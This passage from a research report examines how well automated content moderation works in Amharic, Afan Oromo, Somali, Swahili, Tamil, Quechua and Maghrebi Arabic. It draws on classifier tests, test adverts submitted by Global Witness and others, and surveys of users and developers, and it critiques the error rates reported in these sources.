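Meta reversed its decisions on both posts even though people who read Amharic had already reviewed them. Wrongly removing a post or wrongly leaving it up could also do serious harm. In the first case, the Board's experts advised that Ethiopian media hardly covered the conflict areas and that people relied on Facebook for news of them. Deleting a true report of an atrocity would have deprived readers of information they could not easily get elsewhere.

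### What Chala tested

Chala collected 951 public posts in Amharic and Afan Oromo from Facebook, X and TikTok. The posts date from 2020 to 2025 and come from political activists, influencers and ordinary users. Many concern the Tigray war, the conflicts in the Amhara and Oromia regions, or the 2020 assassination of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa. Two people labelled each post as hate speech, counterspeech or neutral.

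Chala dropped 113 posts that did not fit a simple division into hateful and not hateful, which left 838. Of these, 597 were hateful and 241 were counterspeech or neutral. The two labellers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.971 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). Dropping the 113 posts probably made the test easier than real moderation, which has to deal with such posts too.

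Chala ran three classifiers on the posts. The first, Perspective API, is Google's general toxicity classifier. The second is based on AfroXLMR, a language model for African languages. He trained it further on Amharic posts from AfriHate, a collection of labelled hate speech in 15 African languages. The third, Amharic mBERT, is for Amharic only.

| Tool | Language | Posts scored | Precision | Recall |
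|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original text | Both | 0 of 838 | none | none |
| Perspective, English translation | Amharic | 409 of 470 | 100% | 11% |
| Perspective, English translation | Afan Oromo | 278 of 368 | 100% | 9% |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 470 of 470 | 91% | 64% |
| AfroXLMR | Afan Oromo | 368 of 368 | 94% | 17% |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 470 of 470 | 86% | 56% |

Perspective supports neither language and rejected every post in its original language. On English translations, it caught only 52 of the 502 hateful posts it scored. This is more likely because hateful meaning in Ethiopian politics often depends on proverbs, religious references and allusions to a group, which may look harmless in plain English, than because of translation errors, since people rather than software translated the posts.

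Amharic mBERT did much worse than its developers' results suggested. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92 on posts like those it was trained on and 0.68 on Chala's. A platform that relied on the published score would have greatly underestimated how many errors the classifier would make.

Chala masked explicit slurs in the posts for ethical reasons, which probably lowered recall for all three tools. His labels also follow a scholarly definition of hate speech rather than any one platform's rules, so TikTok or X may allow a post he counts as hateful.

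### Why recall fell from 64% to 17%

AfroXLMR caught 212 of the 331 hateful posts in Amharic but only 45 of the 266 in Afan Oromo. The model was trained on labelled hate speech in Amharic but not in Afan Oromo, so the second test measured how well it could transfer what it had learned to another language. Chala argues that the drop isolates the effect of scarce training data because the model was the same and only the data differed, but the languages differed too. They belong to different branches of the same language family, and Amharic uses the Ge'ez script while Afan Oromo uses the Latin alphabet, so the model could not recognise a shared insult by its spelling.

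Labelled Afan Oromo posts exist, although there are fewer of them. Chala lists the language among the 15 in AfriHate, which seems to contradict his later statement that AfriHate has no training data for it. He also cites a separate Afan Oromo collection from 2022. The 17% therefore shows how a model trained on Amharic performs on Afan Oromo, not how well a model trained on Afan Oromo would do.

Part of the drop may also come from the threshold, because AfroXLMR was much less likely to flag a post in Afan Oromo, whether or not it was hateful. It flagged 49% of all the Amharic posts but only 13% of the Afan Oromo ones. It wrongly flagged 20 of 139 non-hateful posts in Amharic (14%) and, calculating from its precision, 3 of 102 in Afan Oromo (3%).

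The bell-curve model from the earlier threshold example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Applied to these figures, it puts the scores of hateful and non-hateful posts about 1.4 standard deviations apart in Amharic and 0.9 in Afan Oromo. If the Afan Oromo threshold were low enough to flag 14% of the non-hateful posts, as in Amharic, recall would rise from 17% to about 45%. The classifier would still do worse in Afan Oromo, but the gap in recall would be less than half its current size. The 45% estimate is shaky because it depends on three wrongly flagged posts. It would be 62% with one such post and 33% with six.

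### Does under-detection dominate?

In the test, AfroXLMR missed 119 hateful Amharic posts and wrongly flagged 20 others. In Afan Oromo, it missed 221 and wrongly flagged 3. Chala concludes that under-detection is the dominant error for every tool and calls over-enforcement "comparatively rare".

But 71% of the posts in the test were hateful, whereas nearly every post on a platform is permitted. In the test, the classifiers therefore had more than twice as many chances to miss hate speech as to wrongly flag a permitted post.

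The next table applies AfroXLMR's false positive rate of 14% and recall of 64% to a million Amharic posts. The first row has the same share of hate speech as Chala's Amharic sample. The last row uses 0.3%, as in the earlier worked example, a figure taken from a study of one day of Twitter.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
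|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 451,000 | 253,000 | 43,000 | 91% |
| 10% | 64,000 | 36,000 | 129,000 | 33% |
| 1% | 6,400 | 3,600 | 142,000 | 4% |
| 0.3% | 1,920 | 1,080 | 143,000 | 1% |

If 0.3% of posts were hate speech, about 99 of every 100 flagged posts would be permitted content, and wrong flags would outnumber misses by more than 130 to one. The 91% precision is correct for the sample but cannot be assumed for a platform. Recall does not depend on prevalence in this way, so the finding that the best tool misses a third of Amharic hate speech still holds.

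With these error rates, misses in Amharic outnumber wrong flags only if more than 29% of the posts are hateful. For Afan Oromo the threshold is about 3%, because the model flags so few posts. Chala's conclusion is more likely to hold for Afan Oromo than for Amharic. It could hold for both languages in a queue of user-reported posts, where hate speech is much more common than on the platform as a whole.

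Even Perspective's perfect precision proves little. It flagged none of the 185 non-hateful posts it scored, but a tool with a false positive rate of 1.6% would have a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. If 0.3% of posts were hateful and such a tool caught 10% of them, about 2% of its flags would be correct. To show that Perspective would wrongly flag fewer posts than it missed under these conditions, Chala would have needed at least 1,100 non-hateful posts with no false positives.

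The 14% probably isn't the rate for ordinary Amharic posts either. Chala looked for posts about ethnic conflict, so even the non-hateful ones often mentioned the same groups, parties and killings as the hateful ones. Much of what people write on Facebook is about football, weddings or the price of food, and a competent classifier should flag less than 14% of those posts.

The makeup of the errors supports this objection. Counterspeech accounted for 17 of the 20 Amharic posts that AfroXLMR wrongly flagged, and 20 of the 29 that Amharic mBERT wrongly flagged. Chala adds that mBERT flagged 56% of hate speech and almost as high a share of counterspeech. This implies that the Amharic sample had around 40 counterspeech posts and 100 neutral ones. AfroXLMR would then have wrongly flagged about 40% of the counterspeech and 3% of the neutral posts.

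At a prevalence of 0.3%, a false positive rate of 3% still gives a precision of only 6%. Wrong flags would outnumber misses unless the false positive rate fell to about 0.1%, or one permitted post in 900. Everyday posts may well be easy enough to classify at that rate, but the sample contains none, so it cannot be used to test this.

The other objection is that no platform is known to run these tools in Amharic at these settings. Meta has its own classifiers and has said that it keeps a high threshold for deleting hate speech automatically. In the bell-curve model, a threshold that limited AfroXLMR's wrong flags in Amharic to 0.1% of permitted posts would cut its recall to about 5%. In a million posts, a platform using such a tool would miss about 2,860 of the 3,000 hateful ones and wrongly delete about 1,000 permitted ones. Chala may be right that platforms mostly under-enforce in Amharic.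 If so, the likely reason is that platforms can tolerate a weak classifier only if it rarely deletes anything. His test cannot confirm this because it did not include the platforms' own systems.

Chala read the policies and transparency reports of Meta, X and TikTok and found no error rates for Ethiopian languages. After its report for the second half of 2021, X didn't publish another full transparency report until September 2024.

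### Amharic searches on YouTube

A study of YouTube provides better evidence of what a platform itself leaves up, although it concerns sexual videos, not hate speech. For *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, Nigatu and Raji (2024) ran harmless searches in Amharic between December 2022 and April 2023. Their 61 queries included popular searches in Ethiopia and the names of children's programmes. They collected up to 50 results for each query as seen from Ethiopia, the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, for a total of 9,313 videos. To limit the effect of personal history, they did not sign in and cleared the browser before every search.

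Of the 31 queries in Latin letters, 19 returned between 2 and 10 sexual videos in the top 50 results. Of the queries in Ge'ez script, 17 returned between 1 and 12. The worst result, 12 in 50, came from a search for the name of a children's show. YouTube's rules forbid content meant to be sexually gratifying, as well as misleading titles and thumbnails, so the presence of these videos is under-enforcement by YouTube's own standard.

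Many of the uploaders used tricks that work best against a system that can process images and English but not Amharic. Some put explicit Amharic text next to a neutral picture of a woman, or explicit Amharic speech over a harmless video such as a demonstration of website software. Others wrote an innocent description in English and a sexual one in Amharic, or mixed Ge'ez and Latin letters within a word. Uploaders also added the names of famous television shows as hashtags, which helps explain why searches for those shows led to their videos.

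The numbers do not measure the share of forbidden videos on Amharic YouTube, and Nigatu and Raji do not claim that they do. They added harmless tags from sexual videos to their list of queries, which made further hits more likely. Only one of them reads Amharic, so one person did all the labeling. They did not run the same searches in English for comparison, or look for videos that YouTube had wrongly removed. YouTube reported that 9 or 10 of every 10,000 views in the second quarter of 2023 were of content that broke its rules, but did not say which languages that covered.

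The researchers also interviewed 15 Amharic-speaking women, most of them students or graduates, about what they had seen on YouTube. One had looked for a religious song before her morning prayers and found sexual videos instead. Several had reported videos for sexual content, ethnic or religious hatred, or violence. Two were notified that YouTube had taken a video down. One was told that the video was harmless, others heard nothing, and two said they had lost hope after repeated attempts. Another woman kept three accounts so that sexual videos would not appear among sermons and lectures.

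Hate speech got through other checks too, including Facebook's screening of adverts, which approved hateful test adverts in Amharic.

### People who answer hate speech

In Chala's test, the classifiers wrongly flagged counterspeech, which matches what Ethiopians who write counterspeech described to him. He interviewed 21 people between November 2025 and June 2026 and used 20 of the interviews, because one participant withdrew. Of the 20, twelve were mainly fact-checkers, four wrote counterspeech and four did both. He found them through personal referrals and deliberately included people on opposing sides of Ethiopia's ethnic politics.

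Henok (a pseudonym), who runs a fact-checking page on TikTok, thought the system could "detect the sensitive words but not the purpose of the post". When he appealed, he usually got a generic answer or none.

Some interviewees had changed how they wrote, paraphrasing hateful posts instead of quoting them and avoiding words they expected to trigger a removal. Meron, a volunteer who checked facts on Facebook during the Tigray war, sometimes avoided a phrase even when she needed to discuss it. No count of wrong removals includes this loss, because the post that would have been removed never appears. Over time, this avoidance could even make a classifier look more precise. But the interviewees were guessing at how the software worked, and Chala had no platform records to check whether software, a reviewer or a user's report had caused a particular removal.

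The participants, most of them unpaid, also did work that the platforms did not do. Senait, who organises a fact-checking campaign, translates the platforms' rules into Amharic and Afan Oromo and shows users how to report a post. The participants' work suggests that they see a lot of hate speech still online, as expected of people who look for it.

Chala gives a recent example from Afan Oromo. An Ethiopian woman who posted in the language died by suicide in April 2026 after a harassment campaign. TikTok's and Meta's automated systems had flagged neither the abuse nor her last posts, which stayed on Facebook after TikTok had removed them.

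### Mass reporting by rival groups

User reports can also cause wrong removals. Participants on different sides told Chala that political groups organise their followers to report an opponent's posts. Getachew, who works for a local civil society organisation, said that "people use platform rules as weapons in political conflict". The typical sign is a sudden surge of reports on a popular post. Some of these campaigns target real violations, while others target posts the group merely dislikes.

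A false report brings a permitted post before a reviewer or classifier that might otherwise never have acted on it, and each such decision could wrongly remove the post. If a group reported 50 permitted posts by the same person, and the reviewer or classifier made errors at the 14% rate of the best Amharic model, about seven posts would come down. On Facebook, a seventh strike normally stops a user from posting for a day, so the group could silence an opponent who had broken no rule. If the posts were counterspeech and the error rate were 40%, reporting 18 posts would be enough.

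This kind of over-enforcement falls on people with organised enemies rather than evenly on all speakers of a language, so an average error rate for Amharic would barely reflect it. Raising the threshold for automatic deletion might not help much, because the reports can send the posts to human reviewers instead. Chala recommends appeals that are independent of the classifier that first flagged the post. That would help where the classifier was at fault, but an overworked reviewer can repeat the mistake.

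Nobody has published a count of such campaigns in Ethiopia or of the removals they caused. The participants inferred coordination from the timing of the reports, but a widely shared post will attract more reports anyway, including sincere ones. Platforms could test the claim by checking whether the same accounts repeatedly report the same targets and how often reviewers reject their reports. But if platforms discounted every frequent reporter, they would also discount people like Abrham Meareg, who kept reporting the posts about his father because Facebook had not acted.

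## Somali and Swahili: extremist networks and test adverts

Chala tested tools that no platform is known to use in Ethiopia. In Somali and Swahili, researchers have tested Facebook's own moderation by searching for terrorist propaganda that was still online or by submitting hate speech as adverts. These methods show what Facebook missed but not what it wrongly removed.

### Al-Shabaab videos that stayed up for years

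Al-Shabaab is an armed group based in Somalia and linked to al-Qaeda that has also carried out large attacks in Kenya. *Under-Moderated, Unhinged and Ubiquitous* (Ayad, Harrasy and Abdullah A, 2022) is a two-year study of how al-Shabaab and its rival, Islamic State, used Facebook in East Africa. The researchers worked for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism.

The researchers started with five websites that present al-Shabaab propaganda as news, then looked for Facebook pages that belonged to these sites or copied their material. They found 30 public pages in Somali, Swahili and Arabic, with 39,488 followers in total. Over the two years, the pages posted 850 videos, which drew about 450,000 views. Through these pages, the researchers found 445 public profiles that had shared material from at least two of them, although a footnote gives a looser criterion of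 having liked one or two. One Somali-speaking supporter ran 11 of the profiles, so there were fewer people than profiles.

Two official al-Shabaab videos, one showing dead Kenyan soldiers, had been online for six years. A speech in which the group's leader threatened delegates in Somalia's elections drew 88,000 views in six days, but Facebook took almost six months to remove it. In October 2021 a Somali-language page posted four official videos within three weeks. Users shared them 17,800 times, and they stayed up for months.

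Language can explain only part of this. The videos carried the logo of al-Kataib, al-Shabaab's media arm, and software can match a logo or a copied video without understanding Somali. Al-Shabaab's supporters often left this branding unchanged, whereas Islamic State supporters blurred their group's logos or added those of Netflix and Amazon Prime, presumably because Facebook was removing the originals. Ayad and colleagues suspected that Facebook had concentrated on Islamic State. They could not tell whether the database of known terrorist videos that large platforms share included any from al-Kataib. When five users posted the same assassination video, Facebook left some copies up with a warning about violent imagery, apparently because it had recognised the violence but not the group behind it.

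Facebook asked to see the study before publication, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) refused. According to Cara Anna's *Study*, an AP story, the company replied that it had already removed a number of the pages and profiles. It added that its specialist teams included native speakers of Arabic, Somali and Swahili, but gave no numbers. At the time, Facebook published its rules in more than 60 languages, including Swahili but not Somali. ISD's *AI falling short in moderating extremist content on Facebook* (2022) reports that most of the accounts ISD had flagged were gone by the end of July 2022.

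Removing accounts did not keep their owners away for long. Facebook took down another 150 accounts that ISD had flagged in mid-2020, but users often rebuilt the networks under the same names. The researchers also used keywords to select 600 Swahili posts, of which 168 called for violence. Just 33 of the 126 Swahili-language profiles had shared all 600 posts between them, so keeping a few dozen persistent users off the platform could have made a large difference.

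Like the hateful Burmese posts that Reuters collected, these findings do not measure Facebook's recall, because the researchers searched for supporters who were still online.

There is little evidence of over-removal in Somali. Ayad and colleagues note in one sentence that Facebook and other platforms have also mistaken harmless material for terrorist content, but they give no Somali example or figure. The risk is plausible because al-Shabaab's pages imitate news outlets and its supporters post in the same places as journalists. One supporter shared an al-Kataib ambush video in a Facebook group of 112,000 people linked to The Mandera Tribune, a local outlet in Kenya. A classifier trained on al-Shabaab's "news" could easily remove real reporting about the same attacks. Somali journalists and activists may also face the organised mass reporting that Ethiopians described to Chala.

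### Hate speech submitted as adverts

Facebook reviews adverts before they appear, so outsiders can test its moderation without exposing anyone to hate speech. They write an advert that plainly breaks the rules, schedule it for a future date, record Facebook's decision and delete the advert before it runs. The campaign group Global Witness first did this in March 2022 with calls for violence against the Rohingya, taken from the UN's findings on Myanmar.

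The table below lists its main tests of hate speech and threats. The 2022 results come from Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board* (2023). The South African results come from Global Witness (2023) and Context's *How anti-migrant hate speech is spreading online in South Africa*. The companies' replies about South Africa come from Global Witness' *We need to kill them* (2023).

| Test | Adverts | Approved | Company's reply |
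|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, March 2022 | 8 in Burmese | Facebook: all | Meta did not answer Global Witness, but told the AP that it had invested in Burmese staff and technology |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | 12 in Amharic | Facebook: all | Meta agreed that it should not have approved them |
| Kenya, July 2022 | 10 in Swahili, 10 in English | Facebook: all, the English ones after edits | Meta had teams of Swahili speakers, but people and machines make mistakes |
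| Norway, 2022 | 9 in Norwegian, 3 in English | Facebook: all | Meta should not approve such adverts, but these never ran |
| United States, November 2022 | 10 in English, 10 in Spanish | Facebook: 9 in English, 6 in Spanish. TikTok and YouTube suspended the accounts | Meta called the sample small and unrepresentative |
| South Africa, June 2023 | 10 in English and Afrikaans, 9 of them also in Xhosa and Zulu | Facebook, TikTok and YouTube: all but one, refused in English and Afrikaans but approved in Xhosa and Zulu | Meta agreed that the adverts broke its rules. TikTok said its moderators spoke Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu |

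A week after Meta conceded its mistake in Ethiopia, Facebook approved two more hateful test adverts in Amharic from Global Witness. After Meta described its preparations for Kenya's election in a blog post on 20 July 2022, Global Witness resubmitted one advert in Swahili and one in English, and Facebook approved both, according to WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*. Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech* reported that Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission threatened to recommend suspending Facebook in the country.

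Facebook at first rejected the English adverts in Kenya for breaking its policy on grammar and profanity. Global Witness corrected the grammar and removed the swear words, and Facebook then approved the adverts, which still called for ethnic violence. It had approved the Swahili adverts without any edits. The software may therefore have recognised profanity in English but not in Swahili, and missed the incitement in both.

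Other groups have submitted test adverts in languages for which Meta had classifiers. In November 2023 7amleh submitted 19 adverts in Hebrew, some of which called for killing Palestinians, and the same adverts in Arabic. Meta approved them all, although it had had an Arabic classifier for hostile speech for several years. A classifier is of little use if advert review doesn't apply it or sets its threshold too high. Meta did somewhat better in German. Before Germany's election in February 2025, the campaign group Ekō submitted ten adverts containing extremist hate speech, and Meta approved five, according to heise online's *Before the election*.

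### How much ten adverts can prove

Even a small sample is informative when every advert gets through, which weakens Meta's objection to small samples. If Facebook caught half of all adverts like these, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of approving all ten in Swahili. Even if it caught only a quarter, the chance would be less than 6%.

These calculations assume that Facebook's decisions on the adverts were independent, which may be wrong. For example, Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’* explains that the adverts in Ethiopia were images of text on a plain background. If Facebook's software couldn't read Amharic in images, that one fault would explain all twelve approvals, and the hate speech classifier may never have received the words. That would still be a serious failure, but it would need a different remedy.

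Small samples are much less useful for comparing languages, because the same advert can get different decisions. In October 2022 Global Witness submitted ten Spanish-language adverts with false claims about the US midterm elections, and Facebook approved two. Two days later Global Witness resubmitted the same ten from an account inside the United States, and Facebook approved five. A gap of three adverts between two languages could come from the same inconsistency.

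The Irish general election of November 2024 provided a more direct comparison. Global Witness submitted 14 adverts to TikTok in both English and Irish, with false claims such as that people could vote on Facebook. RTÉ reported that TikTok approved three in English and eight in Irish. This is consistent with weaker moderation in Irish, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 12% of the time. The adverts were also harder to detect than those in the earlier tests, because they used odd characters and symbols to get past the software, according to Euronews (2024).

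Global Witness concluded that Meta puts more effort into moderation in the United States than in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya or Norway, but the closest comparison only weakly supports this. Facebook approved nine of ten English death threats against American election workers and all ten English calls for violence in Kenya. It also caught more of the American threats in Spanish than in English. Poor moderation of low-resource languages can't explain these results, although it may have added to the failures in Swahili and Amharic.

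Global Witness also argues that Facebook must miss even more hate speech in ordinary posts, because Meta claims to hold adverts to a stricter standard. The Ethiopian test fits poorly with this argument, because Facebook approved all twelve texts as adverts even though they came from Facebook posts that people had reported, seven of which were no longer on the site. People can report ordinary posts they see, but not unpublished adverts. Meta points out that it may review adverts again after they go live, though by then people may have seen them.

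The tests therefore measure misses at one stage of moderation, before anyone has complained. They are better suited to this than most evidence on low-resource languages because the right answer is known in advance. Meta accepted that the Amharic adverts broke its rules, so there was no dispute over labels, unlike with the Arabic posts. The examples were also blatant, and software that misses a plain call to kill will probably miss subtler hate speech too.

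### Adding harmless adverts

A test made up entirely of forbidden adverts can't detect over-enforcement, because a platform that refused every advert in Swahili would get a perfect score. Including even one harmless advert can change how we interpret the results, as Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) shows. In the weeks before Brazil's presidential election of October 2026, Amnesty submitted 14 Portuguese adverts containing election disinformation to Facebook, along with one neutral advert about the election. Facebook approved eight of the false adverts. It refused the other six and the neutral one on the same ground, that advertisers must verify their identity to run adverts about politics or social issues.

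Facebook refused six of the disinformation adverts (43%) because of their subject, and nothing suggests that it recognised any of the claims as false. Without the neutral advert, those refusals could have been mistaken for detection of disinformation. Meta had not replied by the time Amnesty published the results.

TikTok's refusals are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because it bans all political adverts. A refusal might show only that its software recognised the subject as political. In a test before the 2024 US election, TikTok approved some adverts containing election disinformation despite the ban. Its spokesman told Fortune (2024) that four had wrongly passed the first stage of moderation but had not run. The test also found that the companies had improved since 2022, Facebook most of all, but it included no harmless adverts, so it could not show whether they were also refusing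 more permitted ones.

A fairer test would pair each hateful Swahili advert with a harmless one that names the same ethnic group and uses similar words, such as an appeal to protect people instead of attacking them. Both would use the same format and be submitted from an account with a verified identity, so that the rule on political adverts did not interfere. If Facebook refused 16 of 20 hateful adverts and 2 of 20 harmless ones, it could tell the two apart reasonably well. If it refused 16 of each, it would be reacting to the subject or the language. A test with only the hateful adverts could not distinguish these cases, because it would show 16 refusals in both.

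Twenty pairs would still be too few to measure a low false positive rate. If Facebook approved all 20 harmless adverts, its true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 harmless adverts with no refusals. Global Witness says outsiders can't submit many more adverts than it did, because they would need many Facebook accounts, which Meta forbids. After Global Witness identified the accounts it had used for its tests, Meta banned them. A test that large would probably have to come from Meta or from a regulator with the power to order one.

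### Removal counts in Kenya

Platforms often answer criticism by pointing to how much they remove. In a July 2022 blog post, Meta reported that over six months it had acted on more than 37,000 items in Kenya for hate speech and more than 42,000 for violence and incitement. TikTok's totals are far larger because they cover all its rules. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos in Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second. TikTok also banned more than 43,000 accounts in the first quarter.

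The rise of almost a third could mean that TikTok caught more violations, that it deleted more permitted videos, or simply that Kenyans posted more. The second-quarter total of 592,000 removals also doesn't show how well TikTok moderates. If Kenyans had posted 700,000 forbidden videos that quarter and 95% of the removals were correct, TikTok would have wrongly removed about 30,000 videos and missed about 138,000. If they had posted two million forbidden videos and only 60% of the removals were correct, it would have wrongly removed about 237,000 and missed over 1.6 million. The total also combines videos in Swahili, English, Somali and every other language used in Kenya.

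Chamisa, who runs a company that builds moderation software for African languages, describes a removal that may have been wrong. In February 2025 TikTok took down the account of Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts in Swahili, mostly about politics. Busolo appealed and got the account back, but never learned why TikTok had removed or restored it.

Chamisa also recounts how Bereket Tsegay, a former moderator at TikTok's hub in Kenya, handled videos in languages he did not understand. He spoke Amharic, but his queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had. This approach leaves unreported hate speech online and lets an organised group get a harmless video removed. TikTok would count that video in its removal total just as it would a correctly removed call for violence.

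## Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua: what users and developers report

Test adverts show what Facebook fails to stop, but users see both abuse that stays up and posts of their own that disappear. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit organisation in Washington, asked about both problems in Swahili, Tamil, Quechua (a group of indigenous languages in the Andes) and Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia). *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results. Between March 2024 and April 2025, the researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users, interviewed 69 people, including moderators, platform employees and activists, and held discussions with 39 language technology experts.

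### Who had posts removed

The languages differed much more in removals than in how many users worried about hate speech.

| Language | Users surveyed | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removals | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 78% | 82% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Swahili | 143 | 22% | 50% | 76% |

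The removal figures include correct removals, because the researchers asked whether a platform had ever removed or restricted a user's content for any reason. *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) reports the explanations that 83 Tamil speakers chose. Twelve thought they had broken a rule, while 55 thought the platform wanted to silence them. If the 12 were the only ones at fault, about 48% of the Tamil sample had experienced a wrongful removal. Swahili speakers named breaking the rules as a main reason, so the gap in wrongful removals between the two languages may be wider than the table suggests.

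Only one of the 83 Tamil speakers thought the platform did not understand the language, but language errors could still be common. Users said that removal notices cite the community guidelines without explaining what was wrong, so users cannot tell whether a post was censored or misread.

Even an accurate count of wrongful removals would not give an error rate, because some people post more than others. BSR's per-user comparison of Arabic and Hebrew has the same problem. If software wrongly removes one permitted post in 1,000, someone who has written 250 posts has a 22% chance of having lost at least one, and someone who has written 860 has a 58% chance. The same false positive rate could therefore produce both the Swahili and the Tamil figures.

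The samples were not random either. Local partners, such as the digital rights groups Paradigm Initiative in Kenya and Hiperderecho in Peru, distributed the survey, and respondents received ten dollars. People such groups reach may post more about politics than others and notice removals sooner. The Maghrebi survey also ran in April and May 2024, during the war in Gaza, which many participants blamed for the heaviest censorship they had seen.

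A language's average can also hide differences between its speakers. In *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, Thakur (2026) reanalysed the Quechua survey and found that women were more likely than men to report harassment.

Many Tamil removals probably had more to do with terrorism rules than with the language. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE) fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka until their defeat in 2009, and some platforms list them as terrorists. Interviewees told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms had removed 1980s newspaper clippings about the LTTE and photographs of shopfronts bearing the name Prabhakaran, which was the name of the group's leader but is also a very common Tamil name. One platform took down a picture of a woman holding gloriosa lilies, a flower associated with Tamil nationalism, with the words "We remember and resist". As with "shaheed" in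 Arabic, platforms may have been correctly enforcing a broad rule when they removed the clippings. The shopfront removals look more like false matches.

### Harmful posts that stayed up

CDT's published results show how many users worried about hate speech, but not how many had seen forbidden posts left up. *Analysis of User Behaviour and Awareness of Meta's Content Moderation in India* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. In its survey of Meta users, 91.6% of respondents reported seeing posts they considered hateful, harmful or otherwise offensive at least a few times a month, though Meta's rules will have permitted some of those posts.

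About two-thirds of CDT's respondents had reported a post. Swahili speakers had the best experience. Of the 107 who had reported something, 46% said the platform took action (Elswah 2024, *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*). The rest were split almost evenly between those who said the post stayed up and those who never learned the outcome.

Bhatia and Elswah write that about 63% of Tamil speakers who had reported posts said the content stayed up. However, their chart shows the same share, 69 of 110, as dissatisfied with the platform's response, so the figure may measure satisfaction rather than what happened to the posts. About half of the Maghrebi users who had reported posts were dissatisfied. These percentages can't be used to rank the languages by under-enforcement, because the questions differed between surveys and the platforms may have been right to leave some of the posts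 up.

Individual accounts show that under-removal and over-removal can affect the same person. A Tamil journalist in India reported messages saying "I'm going to kill you" in Tamil, and the platform replied that it had found no violation. When the journalist posted screenshots of abuse to expose it, the platform removed them.

A woman in Tanzania spent a month reporting a Facebook account that impersonated a relative. She then emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone in less than two hours. She blamed the delay on the account being in Swahili, but Meta could apparently recognise the violation once an employee looked at it, so the delay may have come from the review queue.

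Some users take advantage of under-enforcement in Quechua. They told CDT that they used Quechua to post things they expected a platform to remove in Spanish. This fits poorly with the 42% who had lost content, unless many of those removals involved Spanish posts. Many respondents use both languages, and the published figure does not separate removals by language.

### Lost reach

Many respondents also suspected platforms of shadowbanning, or reducing the reach of their posts without telling them. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) cites an Instagram influencer who said their stories usually drew 20,000 viewers but barely 1,000 when they mentioned Palestine. A Tamil journalist with 54,000 followers could predict which political words would leave a post with three likes after ten minutes.

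Platforms do limit reach in this way. A TikTok moderator described a "hard to find" label that keeps a video out of search results, and a former Meta employee said that the company could demote accounts or topics. But a drop in views doesn't show that the platform suppressed a particular post. Followers may have had little interest in the subject, or the platform may have ranked the post low because few people reacted to it. To confirm suppression, researchers would need the platform's own record of the post or many matched posts that differed only in the suspect word, and CDT had neither.

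### One set of rules or several

Meta, YouTube and X apply largely the same moderation rules worldwide, which is one of three approaches CDT identifies. Employees defended this approach as easier to run and as protection against governments that want to censor critics. But rules written elsewhere can miss local abuse. Former Quechua moderators worked with policies translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They left some harmful posts up because the insults had no Spanish equivalent and so matched no rule.

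TikTok adapts some rules to each region. It removed videos of women in short sleeves if they came from a Gulf country but allowed the same videos from Tunisia. It let Kenyans, but not Tanzanians, post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant. Some Indian companies and online forums make similar adjustments for Tamil.

Local rules can make moderation look more accurate without letting people say more. As with the "shaheed" ban, an audit would count removing the Gulf video as correct enforcement, but a woman who wants to challenge the dress code still loses her video. Moderators also confused the regional rules. One moderator had to judge about 170 videos a day, spending 20 seconds to a minute on each.

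JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, takes a third approach, which CDT calls "one language, multi-country". Moderators from each Swahili-speaking country review posts from their own country, according to its laws and customs. This helps with words such as *shoga*, which can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. TikTok has separate rules for the two countries, but the firms that moderate for it hire mostly Kenyans, who may still misunderstand Tanzanian posts. JamiiForums has only three million users and relies mainly on human moderators. Elswah and colleagues consider its approach promising but give no error rates, and they doubt that much larger platforms could copy it.

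### How errors enter a classifier

*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) covers the development side, reporting interviews with 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages. Most were academics, and others worked for start-ups, moderation contractors or large companies, including Meta and TikTok. Elswah took part in both projects, so agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation. The experts described problems at every stage of development, and these can affect all three ways of building a classifier. They gave examples rather than error rates, so the interviews are better evidence of which kind of error a stage can cause than of how many errors it adds.

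Poor access to posts mostly causes moderation tools to miss harmful content. During Kenya's election violence of 2007 and 2008, people used *madoadoa* ("spots") to incite hatred. By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), from a popular song. A classifier trained on the older posts would miss the new usage. Outside researchers struggled to study the change because platforms had restricted access to their data. This mainly affects tools built by outsiders, since platforms have access to their own posts.

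Training text can also lead to wrong removals. An expert who had worked at Meta said that "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") appears in Western news mostly in stories about terrorism, so a model learns to treat an everyday expression of joy or grief as a warning sign. Elswah heard from creators in the Maghreb that Instagram instantly hid comments containing the phrase. The expert's explanation is plausible, but a list of blocked phrases would also hide these comments.

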